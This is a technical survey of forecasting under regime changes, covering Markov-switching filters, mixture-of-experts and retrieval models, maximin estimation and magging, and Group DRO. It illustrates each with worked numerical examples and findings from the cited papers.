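*A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) introduced the standard model of this kind and applied it to US output after the Second World War. In this model, the economy is always in one of a few states, such as expansion or recession, which affect the growth rate but can't be observed directly.

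*Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) presents a simplified version. Growth equals m₁ plus noise in an expansion (state 1) and m₂ plus noise in a recession (state 2). The next state depends only on the current one, with a fixed probability pᵢⱼ that state j follows state i. When the committee that dates US recessions classified one quarter as an expansion, it classified the next one the same way 95% of the time. This suggests a p₁₁ of 0.95, so that expansions last 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 quarters on average.

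The model starts each period with a probability for each state, P₁ and P₂, and revises them when a new observation arrives:

1. Allow for a possible switch. The probability of state j before the new observation is p₁ⱼP₁ + p₂ⱼP₂.
2. Multiply each state's probability by the density of the new observation in that state, which measures how well the state accounts for it.
3. Divide both results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
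4. To forecast the next period, repeat step 1 and average the two states' forecasts, using the new probabilities as weights.

Statisticians call this procedure a filter. It can also be used to estimate the model, because the sum in step 3 is the observation's density under the model, computed before the observation is seen. The analyst chooses the averages, noise variance and transition probabilities that maximize the product of these densities over the whole record. The analyst does not have to label the regimes beforehand. Hamilton obtained nearly the same values from output data alone as from the official recession dates.

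The same filter works for a regression whose slopes depend on the state, as in the two-regime example. *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models* (Boot and Pick, 2014) studies such regressions. Suppose the filter gives each regime a probability of 50%, and the next observation has an input of 1 and an outcome of 0. An input this close to zero is 1.37 times as likely in the late regime as in the early one. Given that input, the outcome is 1.13 times as likely in the late regime, because it is closer to that regime's forecast of 0.1 than to the early regime's 0.5. Together they raise the late regime's probability to 61%. If switches are rare, the slope for the next forecast is then 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.61 × 0.1, or about 0.26.

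### How soon the filter recognizes a regime

One observation rarely identifies the regime, but the evidence accumulates. It is easiest to follow in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two regimes' probabilities, because each observation adds to or subtracts from them.

In the late regime, the difference in input variance (4 against 1) adds about 0.32 to the log odds per observation on average. Starting from even odds, ten observations therefore give odds of about 24 to 1. If both regimes had an input variance of 1 and differed only in slope, each observation would add an average of (0.5 − 0.1)²/2 = 0.08, and reaching the same odds would take about forty observations. In the original example, using the differences in both variance and slope takes about eight. A standard switching regression would still need about forty because it treats the inputs as given and models only the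 outcome, so the analyst has to model the inputs too in order to use the difference in their variance.

The early regime is easier to recognize when it returns, because large inputs are very unlikely in a calm regime, whereas small ones are common in both. Each observation from the early regime adds about 1.1 to the log odds in its favor, so three are enough to recognize it.

If regimes last 1,000 observations on average, however, a switch is improbable at any given moment, so the filter starts with odds well below even and needs more evidence to detect one. If the regimes differ only in slope and each observation provides an average amount of evidence, the filter takes about 45 observations to reach even odds that a switch has happened and about 90 to reach 24 to 1.

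This delay matters most for short regimes. The figures in the table apply when the regimes differ only in slope, are equally common and have an input variance of 1, which makes the pooled slope 0.30. They also require the analyst to know both slopes and the transition probabilities. The figures for the filter are continuous-time approximations.

| Average regime length | Excess error, filter | Excess error, pooled slope |
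|---|---|---|
| 20 observations | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| 100 observations | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 observations | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 observations | 0.001 | 0.040 |

Under these assumptions, the filter never does worse than the pooled slope on average, because its estimate moves toward 0.30 when the current regime is uncertain. But with regimes of 20 observations, it removes only about 15% of the pooled model's excess error.

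Regimes this short are common. In *What's Real About the Business Cycle?* (Hamilton, 2005), a three-state model of monthly US unemployment gives average lengths of about 34 months for normal growth, 4.5 months for mild recessions and 2 months for severe ones. *Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH* (2026), which models the volatility of a price series, estimates that the average crisis lasts 7.6 days in daily data and 3.9 hours in hourly data. A filter can still detect such episodes if they cause a large jump in volatility or in the average, but a change of slope like the one in the example would usually be over before the filter detected it.

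A change in slope alone also does not show up in the inputs. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves that no summary of a fixed model's input-based error estimates can then detect the change better than chance. The filter has to wait for outcomes, and the outcome of a 20-day return forecast is not known until 20 trading days have passed. Sanderink shortened the wait by scoring stock rankings on the part of the period already elapsed. This gave a warning a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of completed forecasts.

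### Mixtures of experts

Neural networks can represent regimes without an explicit hidden state. A mixture of experts, for example, contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that assigns each one a weight. The forecast is the weighted average of the experts' outputs. Training fits the experts and the gate together, so the experts can specialize in different conditions. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Forecasting and Gate-Localized Conformal Prediction for Multivariate Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues.

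The gate can distinguish regimes only by the data it receives. With recent inputs, it could separate the two regimes in the example by their volatility. To detect a change in slope, it would also need recent outcomes. *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) describes a gate that uses both and finds a clear advantage when the experts have specialized.

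*Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (Ye and Borde, 2026) tests whether information about regimes improves such a model. Ye and Borde forecast the volatility of 1,027 US stocks over the next five days. They trained on two years of data, tested on the following quarter, and repeated this 30 times between 2018 and 2025. One network makes a basic forecast from each stock's price history, and four experts add corrections. The gate also receives two regime variables: the market's recent volatility and the part of the stock's volatility that market movements don't explain.

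This model explained 29.2% of the variance in volatility, compared with 28.2% for a single network of similar capacity and 27.3% for a linear model. An ordinary mixture, in which each expert makes a complete forecast, explained only 25.9%. Its training was also unstable, and 24 of its 30 runs ended with extremely poor forecasts for some of the data.

The regime variables contributed almost nothing to the improvement. The average daily rank correlation between forecast and actual volatility was 0.5469 with them and 0.5466 without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. One reason may be that each stock's price history already shows whether markets are turbulent. When Ye and Borde gave the regime variables directly to the single network, its forecasts worsened and all 30 runs became unstable. The experiment is stronger evidence for making small corrections to a common forecast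 than for using regime information. Because it used only two years of training data at a time, it also doesn't show whether experts could make good use of a long history.

### Models that look up past examples

A model can also adapt without changing its coefficients if its input includes recent examples and their outcomes. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that takes an entire labeled dataset as input and predicts new cases in one pass. Its developers pretrained it on simulated datasets whose underlying relations change over time, to teach it to respond to such changes.

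A long history may not fit into a model's input, so *Learning to Query History* (Gammell, Thapaliya and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to choose which past examples to look up. Each past example has a short numerical description, called a key. For a new case, one network produces several queries, compares them with all the keys, and draws a few examples at random, favoring better matches. A second network then uses these examples to classify the case. Both networks are trained to reduce classification errors, so the first learns to choose examples that help the second.

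Gammell and colleagues simulated two classes whose boundary rotated steadily by 180 degrees. They trained a system on the first half of the rotation and let it look up 16 of 128 earlier examples for each case. In the second half, its accuracy fell less than that of a classifier without access to past examples. In another test, only one of up to 256 past items contained the answer, and the system learned to find it.

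They then trained a classifier on Amazon electronics reviews from before 2014 to label reviews as positive or negative. The natural change in later reviews hardly hurt an ordinary classifier, so they created a larger change by counting a review as positive if it gave more than three stars before 2014 but more than one star afterward. Looking up the labels of four past reviews reduced the loss of accuracy this caused. Looking up the full reviews along with their labels did not, perhaps because the text obscured the useful signal. Even with labels alone, accuracy declined after 2014.

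This result is closer to discounting than to recognizing an old regime. The new threshold had never applied before, so no old review could reveal it. The system searched only the latest 1.9 million reviews, which new reviews would completely replace in about six months at the average posting rate after 2014. The result depended on correctly labeled recent examples, which many applications don't have.

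Finding a truly similar episode in a long history is harder. Zhou and Fouché (2026) point out in *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* that even when a past stretch closely resembles recent data, what followed it may differ from what comes next. In the two-regime example, identical recent inputs can occur in both regimes. Their method therefore picks examples from varied periods instead of only the closest matches, and it improved average accuracy on eight datasets.

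Some of the benefit of retrieval may be unrelated to regimes. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) finds that the benefit depends mainly on the length of the model's input window relative to the dominant cycle. With a window of 12 time steps, repeating the cycle without any trained model beat trained networks on four of seven benchmarks. Retrieving old data helped largely because the window was too short to show the whole cycle.

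### Why good fits have often given poor forecasts

Markov-switching models have a reputation for describing the past well and forecasting badly. Boot and Pick cite such results for exchange rates, US output, unemployment and house prices. Dacco and Satchell offered an explanation in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999). Using a simple model of exchange rates, they showed that a small error rate in predicting the next regime can make forecasts worse than the random-walk forecast of no change, even when the analyst knows the true model.

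Picking one regime can produce worse forecasts than ignoring regimes. Suppose two equally common regimes call for forecasts that differ by d. Choosing the wrong one adds d² to the squared error, while always using the midpoint adds d²/4, so an analyst who picks one regime has to be right more than 75% of the time to beat the midpoint. If one regime occurs only a tenth of the time, always using the long-run average adds 0.09d² on average, and the analyst has to be right more than 91% of the time. Weighting each regime's forecast by its probability, as the filter does, avoids this loss if the probabilities are right, but estimated probabilities may be too confident.

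Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, simulated series of 200 observations from switching models, using parameter values close to those estimated for US output. They then compared a fitted switching model with a linear one. Although the data contained regimes, the switching model reduced the average absolute error by at most 12%, and this advantage disappeared at longer horizons.

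On average, about 60% of the total error came from failing to predict future regimes. Knowing the current regime quickly becomes less useful. If the two regimes have a 95% and a 70% chance of continuing into the next period, the effect of that knowledge on the forecast is multiplied by 0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65 each period, so 18% of it remains after four periods.

Uncertainty about the current regime contributed almost nothing in these simulations because the regimes' averages were far apart relative to the noise. A single observation typically added 4 or more to the log odds. Recognition is slower in the slope-only example, where an observation typically adds only 0.08, so an analyst has trouble identifying the current regime as well as predicting the next one.

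Supporters of switching models reply that the choice of test period explains much of the poor record. In a model with low, middle and high growth regimes, a linear forecast can be best in the middle regime. According to *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015), tests of US output forecasts relied mostly on the Great Moderation, the long period of stable growth that began in the 1980s. The criticism is fair, but it also means that switching models may offer little benefit for decades at a time.

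Later comparisons are mixed. Guidolin and Chincoli (2017), in *Linear and Nonlinear Predictability in Investment Style Factors*, found no evidence that complex models, including switching models, were uniformly more accurate than a naive forecast of investment returns. Sanderink added regime estimates to a model that predicts how badly a stock ranking will err on each stock, and its accuracy, measured by correlation, changed by less than 0.001. But *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity* (2026) reports better forecasts of ten US economic and financial series from models whose noise variances switch between regimes. The volatility model in *Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH* also beat a version without regimes. Both gains involve volatility regimes, which a filter can recognize much faster than a change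 in slope.

### Choosing and estimating the regimes

The filter uses only the regimes the analyst specifies, and the right number of regimes is hard to determine. The usual test for comparing a model with a larger one doesn't apply, because the transition probabilities have no true values if there is only one regime. Specialized tests sometimes give a clear answer. For US unemployment, Hamilton obtained a test statistic of 26.0 in favor of switching, well above the 4.0 needed.

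Regimes estimated from financial data are often more doubtful. In *Predicting Factor Decay* (2026), the regimes estimated from returns in decimals matched those estimated from the same returns in percentages only 86.3% of the time. Increasing the number of variables from 6 to 18 cut the share of time classified as normal from 53.6% to 28.5%. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) compares several methods on the same daily market data. One found periods of low and high volatility, while the others found regimes that didn't match known market events. No method found meaningful regimes in monthly data. *Explainable Regime Aware Investing* (2026) chooses the number of regimes by how well the model predicts the next observation, which at least ties the choice to forecasting.

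Splitting the record also leaves less data for each regime. Boot and Pick consider a series of 50 observations, only five of them from the regime that will apply next. Estimating that regime's average from the five observations adds 20% to the expected squared error. If the regimes hardly differ, using all 50 adds only 2%. Their method gives some weight to observations from other regimes and accounts for uncertainty about which regime each observation belongs to. Over 124 quarters of US output, it forecast significantly better than the standard switching method. In one of their three-regime examples, the best weights are equal for all observations, which is the same as pooled training.

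A new regime may resemble none of the old ones. Suppose the slope changes to −0.3, both known regimes have an input variance of 1, and the filter includes only the slopes 0.5 and 0.1. Each observation then adds 0.24 to the log odds for the late regime, three times as much as an observation from that regime would. The filter soon assigns the late regime a probability near 1, but only because 0.1 is closer than 0.5 to the true slope. Its explained variance would be −0.07, which is worse than a constant forecast but better than the −0.27 from the pooled slope of 0.30.

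Some models treat each regime as new. As Hamilton explains, these models describe the past without assuming that regimes return, but they need a further assumption to forecast across a future break. One proposal is to learn from earlier breaks how large changes tend to be and how long regimes last, which requires a record with many breaks.

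## Training for the worst period instead of the average

Training for the worst period produces a single fixed model that performs as well as possible in the period of the record where it does worst. It does not require estimating the current regime or forecasting the next one.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann measure performance by explained variance. Their maximin estimator is the set of coefficients β that makes the smallest of

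V₁(β), V₂(β), …, V_G(β)

as large as possible, where V_g(β) is the explained variance in regime g. In the two-regime example, a slope of β explains 4β − 4β² in the early regime and 0.2β − β² in the late one. The late figure is lower for every slope between 0 and 1, so the late regime alone determines the answer. Its explained variance peaks at 0.01, when the slope is 0.1. The maximin slope is therefore 0.1, compared with a pooled slope of 0.42. It beats a constant forecast in both regimes, but in the early one it explains only 0.36 out of a possible 1.00.

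### The point nearest zero

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that if the inputs have the same variances and correlations in every regime, the maximin coefficients are the point nearest zero in the convex hull of the regimes' true coefficients. Each regime's coefficients are one point, and the hull is the set of all weighted averages of these points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For two regimes the hull is a line segment, and for three it is usually a triangle.

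The proof is short when the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In a regime with true coefficients b, the variance explained by the coefficients β is then 2β·b − β·β, where β·b is the sum of the products of matching coefficients.

1. This expression is linear in b, so no weighted average of regimes can be worse for the model than the worst single regime. The search for the worst case can therefore cover the whole hull without changing the result.
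2. Let b* be the point of the hull nearest zero. Moving from b* toward any other point b of the hull cannot reduce the distance to zero, which implies that b*·b is at least b*·b*. The coefficients b* therefore explain at least b*·b* in every regime.
3. Any other β explains b*·b* − (β − b*)·(β − b*) at the point b*, which is less than b*·b*. Since b* is a weighted average of the regimes, β does at least as badly in one of them. Its worst case is therefore worse than that of b*.

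The proof also shows that the size of the guarantee is the squared distance from zero to the hull. For correlated inputs, the same argument works with distance measured as the standard deviation of the predictions.

In the example with coefficients (1, h), the hull is the segment from (1, −4) to (1, 6), and its nearest point to zero is (1, 0). This point is the model without the second input. That model's explained variance stayed at 1 throughout the record.

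If a single input has a positive slope in some regimes and a negative one in others, the hull contains zero, so the maximin slope is zero and the model always predicts the average. Any other slope would do worse in at least one regime. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat an estimate of zero as a warning that ordinary regression may mislead, because its forecasts can have the wrong sign in some regimes. With several inputs, a change of sign does not always remove an input. If the coefficients are (2, −1) in one regime and (−1, 2) in the other, both effects change sign, but the point in the hull nearest zero is (0.5, 0.5), which has an explained variance of 0.5 in each regime.

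Adding a regime never shrinks the hull, so the maximin estimate either stays the same or moves toward zero. Suppose the two-regime record gained a third regime of the same length, with a slope of 5 and an input variance of 1. The pooled slope would rise from 0.42 to 1.18, while the maximin slope would stay at 0.1.

### Choosing the blocks

An analyst rarely knows where regimes begin and end. For time-ordered data, Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose cutting the record into blocks of consecutive observations and treating each block as a group. This works if each regime that determines the nearest point fills at least one whole block. The other blocks may contain a mixture of regimes.

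Three equal blocks are enough in the two-regime example because the last block lies entirely in the late regime. If the late regime covered only the last 50,000 of the 600,000 observations, the last of three blocks would contain 150,000 early observations and 50,000 late ones, and its least-squares slope would be 0.47. The estimator would return that slope, and its explained variance in the late regime would be −0.13. With twelve blocks, the last would contain only late observations, and the estimator would return 0.1.

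Small blocks also have a drawback, because noise in a block's estimate can look like a bad regime. Suppose the true slope is 0.1 throughout a record of 1,000 observations, with input and noise variances of 1. If the record is cut into ten blocks of 100, each block's slope estimate has a standard error of 0.1. There is an 82% chance that at least one estimate is negative, in which case the maximin estimate is zero. With ten blocks of 10,000, the smallest estimate would average about 0.085, close to the true slope.

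Meinshausen and Bühlmann's error bound depends on block size in the same way. For a version of the estimator that limits the total size of the coefficients, the worst-case explained variance falls short of the best possible by at most a multiple of 1/√m, where m is the number of observations per block. The bound does not include the total number of observations. Cutting 600,000 observations into 600 blocks instead of three therefore makes the bound about 14 times looser, apart from a logarithmic factor.

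They also calculate how short the blocks need to be when the coefficients jump at random times. Suppose each observation has a 1 in 60,000 chance of triggering a new draw from two possible regimes. Dividing the record into blocks of up to 750 observations then produces the necessary pure blocks with 90% probability, provided that the record is long enough to include both regimes. Longer blocks may also work, since the calculation uses rough inequalities. The calculation still shows that the estimator's effective sample can be modest even when the record is large.

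The three blocks of the euro-dollar example were much longer than that. Meinshausen and Bühlmann computed the estimator there with a series of weighted least-squares fits, resetting the blocks' weights after each fit almost in inverse proportion to explained variance. They present this as an approximation to the worst-case criterion, but such weights come closer to maximizing the product of the blocks' explained variances. In the two-regime example, maximizing that product would give a slope of 0.13 instead of 0.10. The good test performance is therefore evidence for balancing the periods more evenly, and only indirect evidence for the strict worst-case criterion.

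Their other experiment used annual reports that US companies filed from 1996 to 2000 to predict how volatile a company's stock would be in the twelve months after the report, relative to its earlier volatility. The inputs were the frequencies of up to 4.3 million words and word pairs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann trained on 3,000 reports, tested on about 16,000, and compared pooled LASSO and ridge regression with a simplified maximin estimator. This version uses the smallest coefficients that keep the relationship between forecasts and outcomes at or above a set positive minimum in every block.

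They scored each model on random groups of 500 reports. The pooled models' scores varied more from group to group, and their performance dropped more from training to test data, especially for ridge regression. With 10,000 inputs or fewer, the pooled LASSO selected no inputs, while the maximin version still found a weak signal. With three fixed blocks, the maximin version was about a thousand times faster to compute than pooled ridge regression. But random groups mix reports from different years, so the scores are weak evidence of performance in the worst year. The experiment supports the simplified estimator's stability and speed more strongly than its ability to withstand a change of regime.

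### Magging and confidence regions

Bühlmann and Meinshausen later found an easier way to compute the estimator, which they call magging, short for maximin aggregating. The analyst fits a separate model to each block, then takes a weighted average of the models, again with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The weights are chosen to minimize the sum of squares of the averaged predictions. By the theorem, the result estimates the point nearest zero. An effect with the same sign in every block survives, because no weighted average can cancel it. For block coefficients of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), each model gets half the weight. The models can be fitted on separate computers, and each can use any regression method.

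Magging has the same bias toward zero when blocks are small. In *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2018) derived confidence regions for the maximin coefficients and tested them on simulated data. With three inputs and 100 observations per group, regions meant to contain the true coefficients 95% of the time did so 92% of the time. With 80 inputs and 200 observations per group, they did so only 38% of the time, and it took 4,000 observations per group to reach 92%. The regions are usually too wide when different weights on the groups lead to the same nearest point, as in the (1, h) example.

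*Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) handles unstable weights by simulation. The method draws many plausible values for the quantities that determine the weights, recalculates the weights for each draw, and builds a confidence interval from the results. The paper also offers a penalized version that pulls the weights toward equality. This makes them more stable, but the estimate becomes a compromise between the maximin coefficients and a plain average.

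Magging can also miss the best solution when the distribution of the inputs changes between periods. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) prove in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that the model with the smallest worst-case error may then not be a weighted average of the separate models. Their method instead sets a random forest's predictions to minimize the largest error across periods directly. In a simulation with three groups, the average squared distance from the ideal worst-case forecast was 2.3 for their method, 4.5 for magging and 7.0 for an ordinary pooled forest.

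When inputs shift, the analyst often has current inputs before the matching outcomes arrive. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses these inputs to fix the input distribution in its current form, so the worst case covers only changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### Group DRO

Neural networks need a different training procedure, because their parameters have no simple hull. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) chooses the parameters θ that minimize the largest average loss in any group:

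minimize over θ: max { L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_G(θ) }

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the standard training loop. It gives every group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
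3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until the model fits them better. If two groups started with equal weights, their losses stayed at 1.5 and 0.5, and η were 0.1, their weights would be 73% and 27% after ten draws from each group.

Sagawa and colleagues grouped their data by combinations of the correct answer and a feature that usually went with it, not by time period. In one task, a network had to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by treating signs of being male as evidence of dark hair. The table gives accuracy on new pictures.

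| Training | Average, pooled | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, pooled | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, Group DRO made no difference. The network could fit the training pictures almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was close to zero, leaving no worst group to improve. The failure appeared only on new pictures. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so some training errors remain. With pooled training, these errors fall mostly in the smallest group, while Group DRO spreads them more evenly.

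Drawing equally often from every group also helped on the photographs, with 83.3% accuracy in the worst group against 88.9% for Group DRO after further tuning. On a language task, it did slightly worse than pooled training, scoring 64.8% against 66.4%, while Group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal weights overemphasized a rare group that the network could already fit.

Group DRO lowered average accuracy on the photographs by only two or three points, partly because the images show who is in them, so a network can treat the groups differently. The inputs give no such sign of a change in slope. In the two-regime example, making a single slope more accurate in one regime makes it less accurate in the other, so improving the worst case is likely to reduce average accuracy more when the relation itself changes.

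Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the objective but tries to prevent the weights from concentrating too heavily on one group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which had only five training scans in one of its groups, reports that the weights can collapse onto a single hard group when the dataset is small and η is large. To prevent this, it adds a penalty for unequal weights. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) does the same for speech models. With a penalty of strength λ, the best weights are proportional to exp(L_g/λ), so the analyst can choose any compromise between equal weights and the strict worst case by changing λ. For two groups with losses of 1.5 and 0.5, the harder group gets 52% of the weight with λ = 10, 73% with λ = 1 and almost all of it with λ = 0.1.

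Another weakness of Group DRO is that it assumes the training data describe each group accurately, which may not hold for small groups or groups that change. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also guards against moderate changes within each group. They tested it by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, using training data in which all levels of education were equally common and test data with the natural mix. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for pooled training, 56% for Group DRO and 61% for their method. Pooled training also had the lowest average accuracy across the six groups, at 55% against 70% and 71%. This average counts each group equally, even though one contains 64% of the people, so it does not show that pooled training classified fewer people correctly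 overall.

The argument for Group DRO is most direct when the mix of groups changes over time. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example that groups patients by which set of tests they had. Each group's share of the training data reflects how often doctors ordered that set at the time, which changes. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss regardless of these shares, and the average loss cannot exceed that loss under any new mix of the same groups.

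### Why the choice of loss matters

Group DRO usually compares raw losses, which include noise that no model can remove. In the two-regime example, the mean squared error is 4(0.5 − β)² plus the noise variance in the early regime, and (β − 0.1)² plus the noise variance in the late one. If the noise variances are equal, the larger of the two errors is minimized where they are equal, at a slope of about 0.37.

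Now suppose the early noise variance is 2 and the late one is still 1. A slope of 0.5 fits the early period perfectly, but the error there is still 2.00, compared with 1.16 in the late period. Any other slope would raise the early error, so 0.5 minimizes the larger of the two errors. If the late noise variance is 2 instead, the same reasoning gives a slope of 0.1. Moving the extra noise from the early period to the late one therefore moves the answer from one end of the range to the other, even though the relation between input and outcome in each period is unchanged.

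Explained variance avoids this because it subtracts the error of a constant forecast, which contains the same noise. Another option is regret, the amount by which a model's error exceeds that of the best possible model of the same type for that regime. Freni and colleagues show that, if the models can represent each regime's true relation, minimizing the largest regret gives the same answer as minimizing the largest squared error without noise. The four criteria give these slopes:

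| Criterion | Equal noise | Early noise variance 2 | Late noise variance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average squared error (pooled) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Smallest worst squared error | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Smallest worst regret | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Largest worst explained variance (maximin) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Regret and explained variance both remove the noise, but regret compares the model with the best possible error, while explained variance compares it with a constant forecast. A slope of 0.37 has an error 0.07 above the best possible in each regime. Its average explained variance is 0.434, almost as high as the pooled model's 0.441, but in the late regime it is −0.06, which is worse than a constant forecast. The maximin slope never does worse than a constant forecast, but its error in the early regime is 0.64 above the best possible. Analysts have reason to prefer explained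 variance if they mainly want to avoid harmful forecasts, and regret if they want to avoid missing a strong relation.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prefer the constant forecast as a standard partly because extreme regimes cannot pull the estimate away from zero. With the third regime, which has a slope of 5, minimizing the worst regret would require a slope of 2.0 instead of 0.37. They also point out that the pooled model would not work as a standard. Any slope above the pooled slope of 0.42 would do worse than the pooled model in the late regime, and any slope below it would do worse in the early regime, so minimizing the worst case would leave the slope at 0.42.

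Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an even simpler example of how noise can mislead. One source always produces 0.1, while the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single forecast, either 0.3 or 0.6, must be used for both. The worst mean squared error is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so minimizing it favors 0.6, which is slightly better for the noisy source. The worst regret, measured against the better of the two forecasts for each source, is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so minimizing regret favors 0.3.

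They also construct a case in which minimizing regret selects the worse of two models. Model A has no error in the first period but an error of 1.0 in the second. Model B has errors of 0.5 and 0.9, and model C has errors of just over 0.5 in the first period and 0.4 in the second. Model C is clearly a better compromise than B, but minimizing regret selects B because C's first-period error is slightly further from zero. Model A sets that standard of zero even though it is useless in the second period. In practice, a flexible model can set such a standard by overfitting a short period.

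In experiments too, the advantage of regret depends on the noise. In simulations in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), the pooled model's worst regret rose sharply as the mix of groups shifted, and by more than that of three alternatives. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) compared a method based on regret with Group DRO on the celebrity photographs. The regret method was slightly worse at limiting regret on the original data but better after the researchers added different amounts of noise to the groups. Financial records resemble the photographs with added noise, because volatility differs greatly between periods. Choosing the worst period by raw loss would therefore tend to pick the most turbulent one, whether or not the model had failed there.

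### The worst period as a tiebreaker

An analyst can also keep pooled training and use the worst period only to choose the model's settings, such as the size of a decision tree or the learning rate. *HyperTime* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the validation data into consecutive periods. Among the settings whose average loss over these periods is within about 1% of the lowest, it chooses the one with the smallest loss in its worst period.

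On a dataset of ship power consumption, models chosen this way had an average test loss of 1,109, compared with 1,240 for default settings and between 1,476 and 1,967 for three standard search methods. The loss in the worst test period was 1,397, down from 1,936 with default settings. The gains on two other datasets were much smaller. On the yearbook portraits, average accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 83.9% for the best standard search and 77.7% for ordinary training without a search, so a standard search gave most of the improvement over ordinary training.

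Zhang and colleagues tested one version of the method that prioritized the worst period over the average and another that used the worst period alone. Both did worse than the version that prioritized the average over the worst period. Dividing the validation data by date also worked better than dividing it randomly. These tests concern choosing settings, not coefficients, but they suggest that the worst period is more useful for deciding between models that are about equally good on average than as the only goal.

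### Relations that never change

Invariant prediction selects only the inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in every period. The idea comes from research on causal inference. If an outside event changes other variables but does not act on the outcome directly, the outcome still depends on its causes in the same way, so a model that uses only those causes should keep working.

In the (1, h) example, this approach gives the same forecast as the maximin estimator, since only the first input has a constant effect. In the two-regime example, the only input's slope changes, so this approach has no invariant effect to use, whereas the maximin estimator still keeps a slope of 0.1.

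Invariance can also serve as a constraint on pooled training. Agarwal and Zhang describe one version that minimizes the pooled loss while keeping regret below a limit in every period. With a limit of 0.08, the two-regime example would have a slope of 0.38. With a limit below 0.07, there would be no solution, and the analyst would at least learn that no single slope fits both regimes well. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) finds that no efficient algorithm can reliably find invariant inputs in the worst case, although additional assumptions make the problem manageable.

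### The price of caution

Critics of worst-case training object that it sacrifices too much average performance. In the two-regime example, the maximin slope explains 0.185 of the variance on average, less than half of the pooled model's 0.441. The maximin estimator can outperform the pooled model only if unfavorable regimes become more common. Its slope is 0.1, the same as from discarding the early data, so it again matches the pooled model when the early regime has a one in seven chance of returning.

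With many regimes, maximin training can lose all of the explained variance. In the earlier example, slopes were drawn at random with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ten such regimes include both positive and negative slopes more than 97% of the time, and the maximin estimate is then zero, however many observations each regime contains. Pooling those ten regimes gave an expected explained variance of 0.006. Adding more regimes would have raised that figure toward 0.010, but it can never move the maximin estimate away from zero.

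Meinshausen and Bühlmann allow for a less strict version that protects against only most coefficient values, such as 90% or 95% of them. That helps if a few outliers cause the problem, but not in this example, where about three regimes in ten have a negative slope. Defenders of worst-case training can reply that the pooled model's expected gain was tiny and that it did much worse than a constant forecast in some regimes. Whether the gain is worth the risk depends on how much damage a bad period would do, since a trader who has borrowed heavily may go bankrupt before earning the average return.

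Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation* that, when data is ordered in time, the group that did worst in the past may not be the group that matters in the future. They study how to recommend new products and videos that have no viewing history yet, when the kinds of items that are popular keep changing. Standard Group DRO may concentrate on a rare kind of item that is about to disappear. Their method scores each group partly by its loss and partly by how much training on it would help in all periods, with exponentially more weight on recent ones. It improved recommendations on three datasets.

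The maximin estimator also ignores the order of the periods. If the strong regime in the two-regime example came last, the maximin slope would still be 0.1, even though the slope in the latest 300,000 observations would be 0.5. Giving recent data more weight in worst-case training would reduce this problem, but the analyst would again have to decide how quickly to discount older data.

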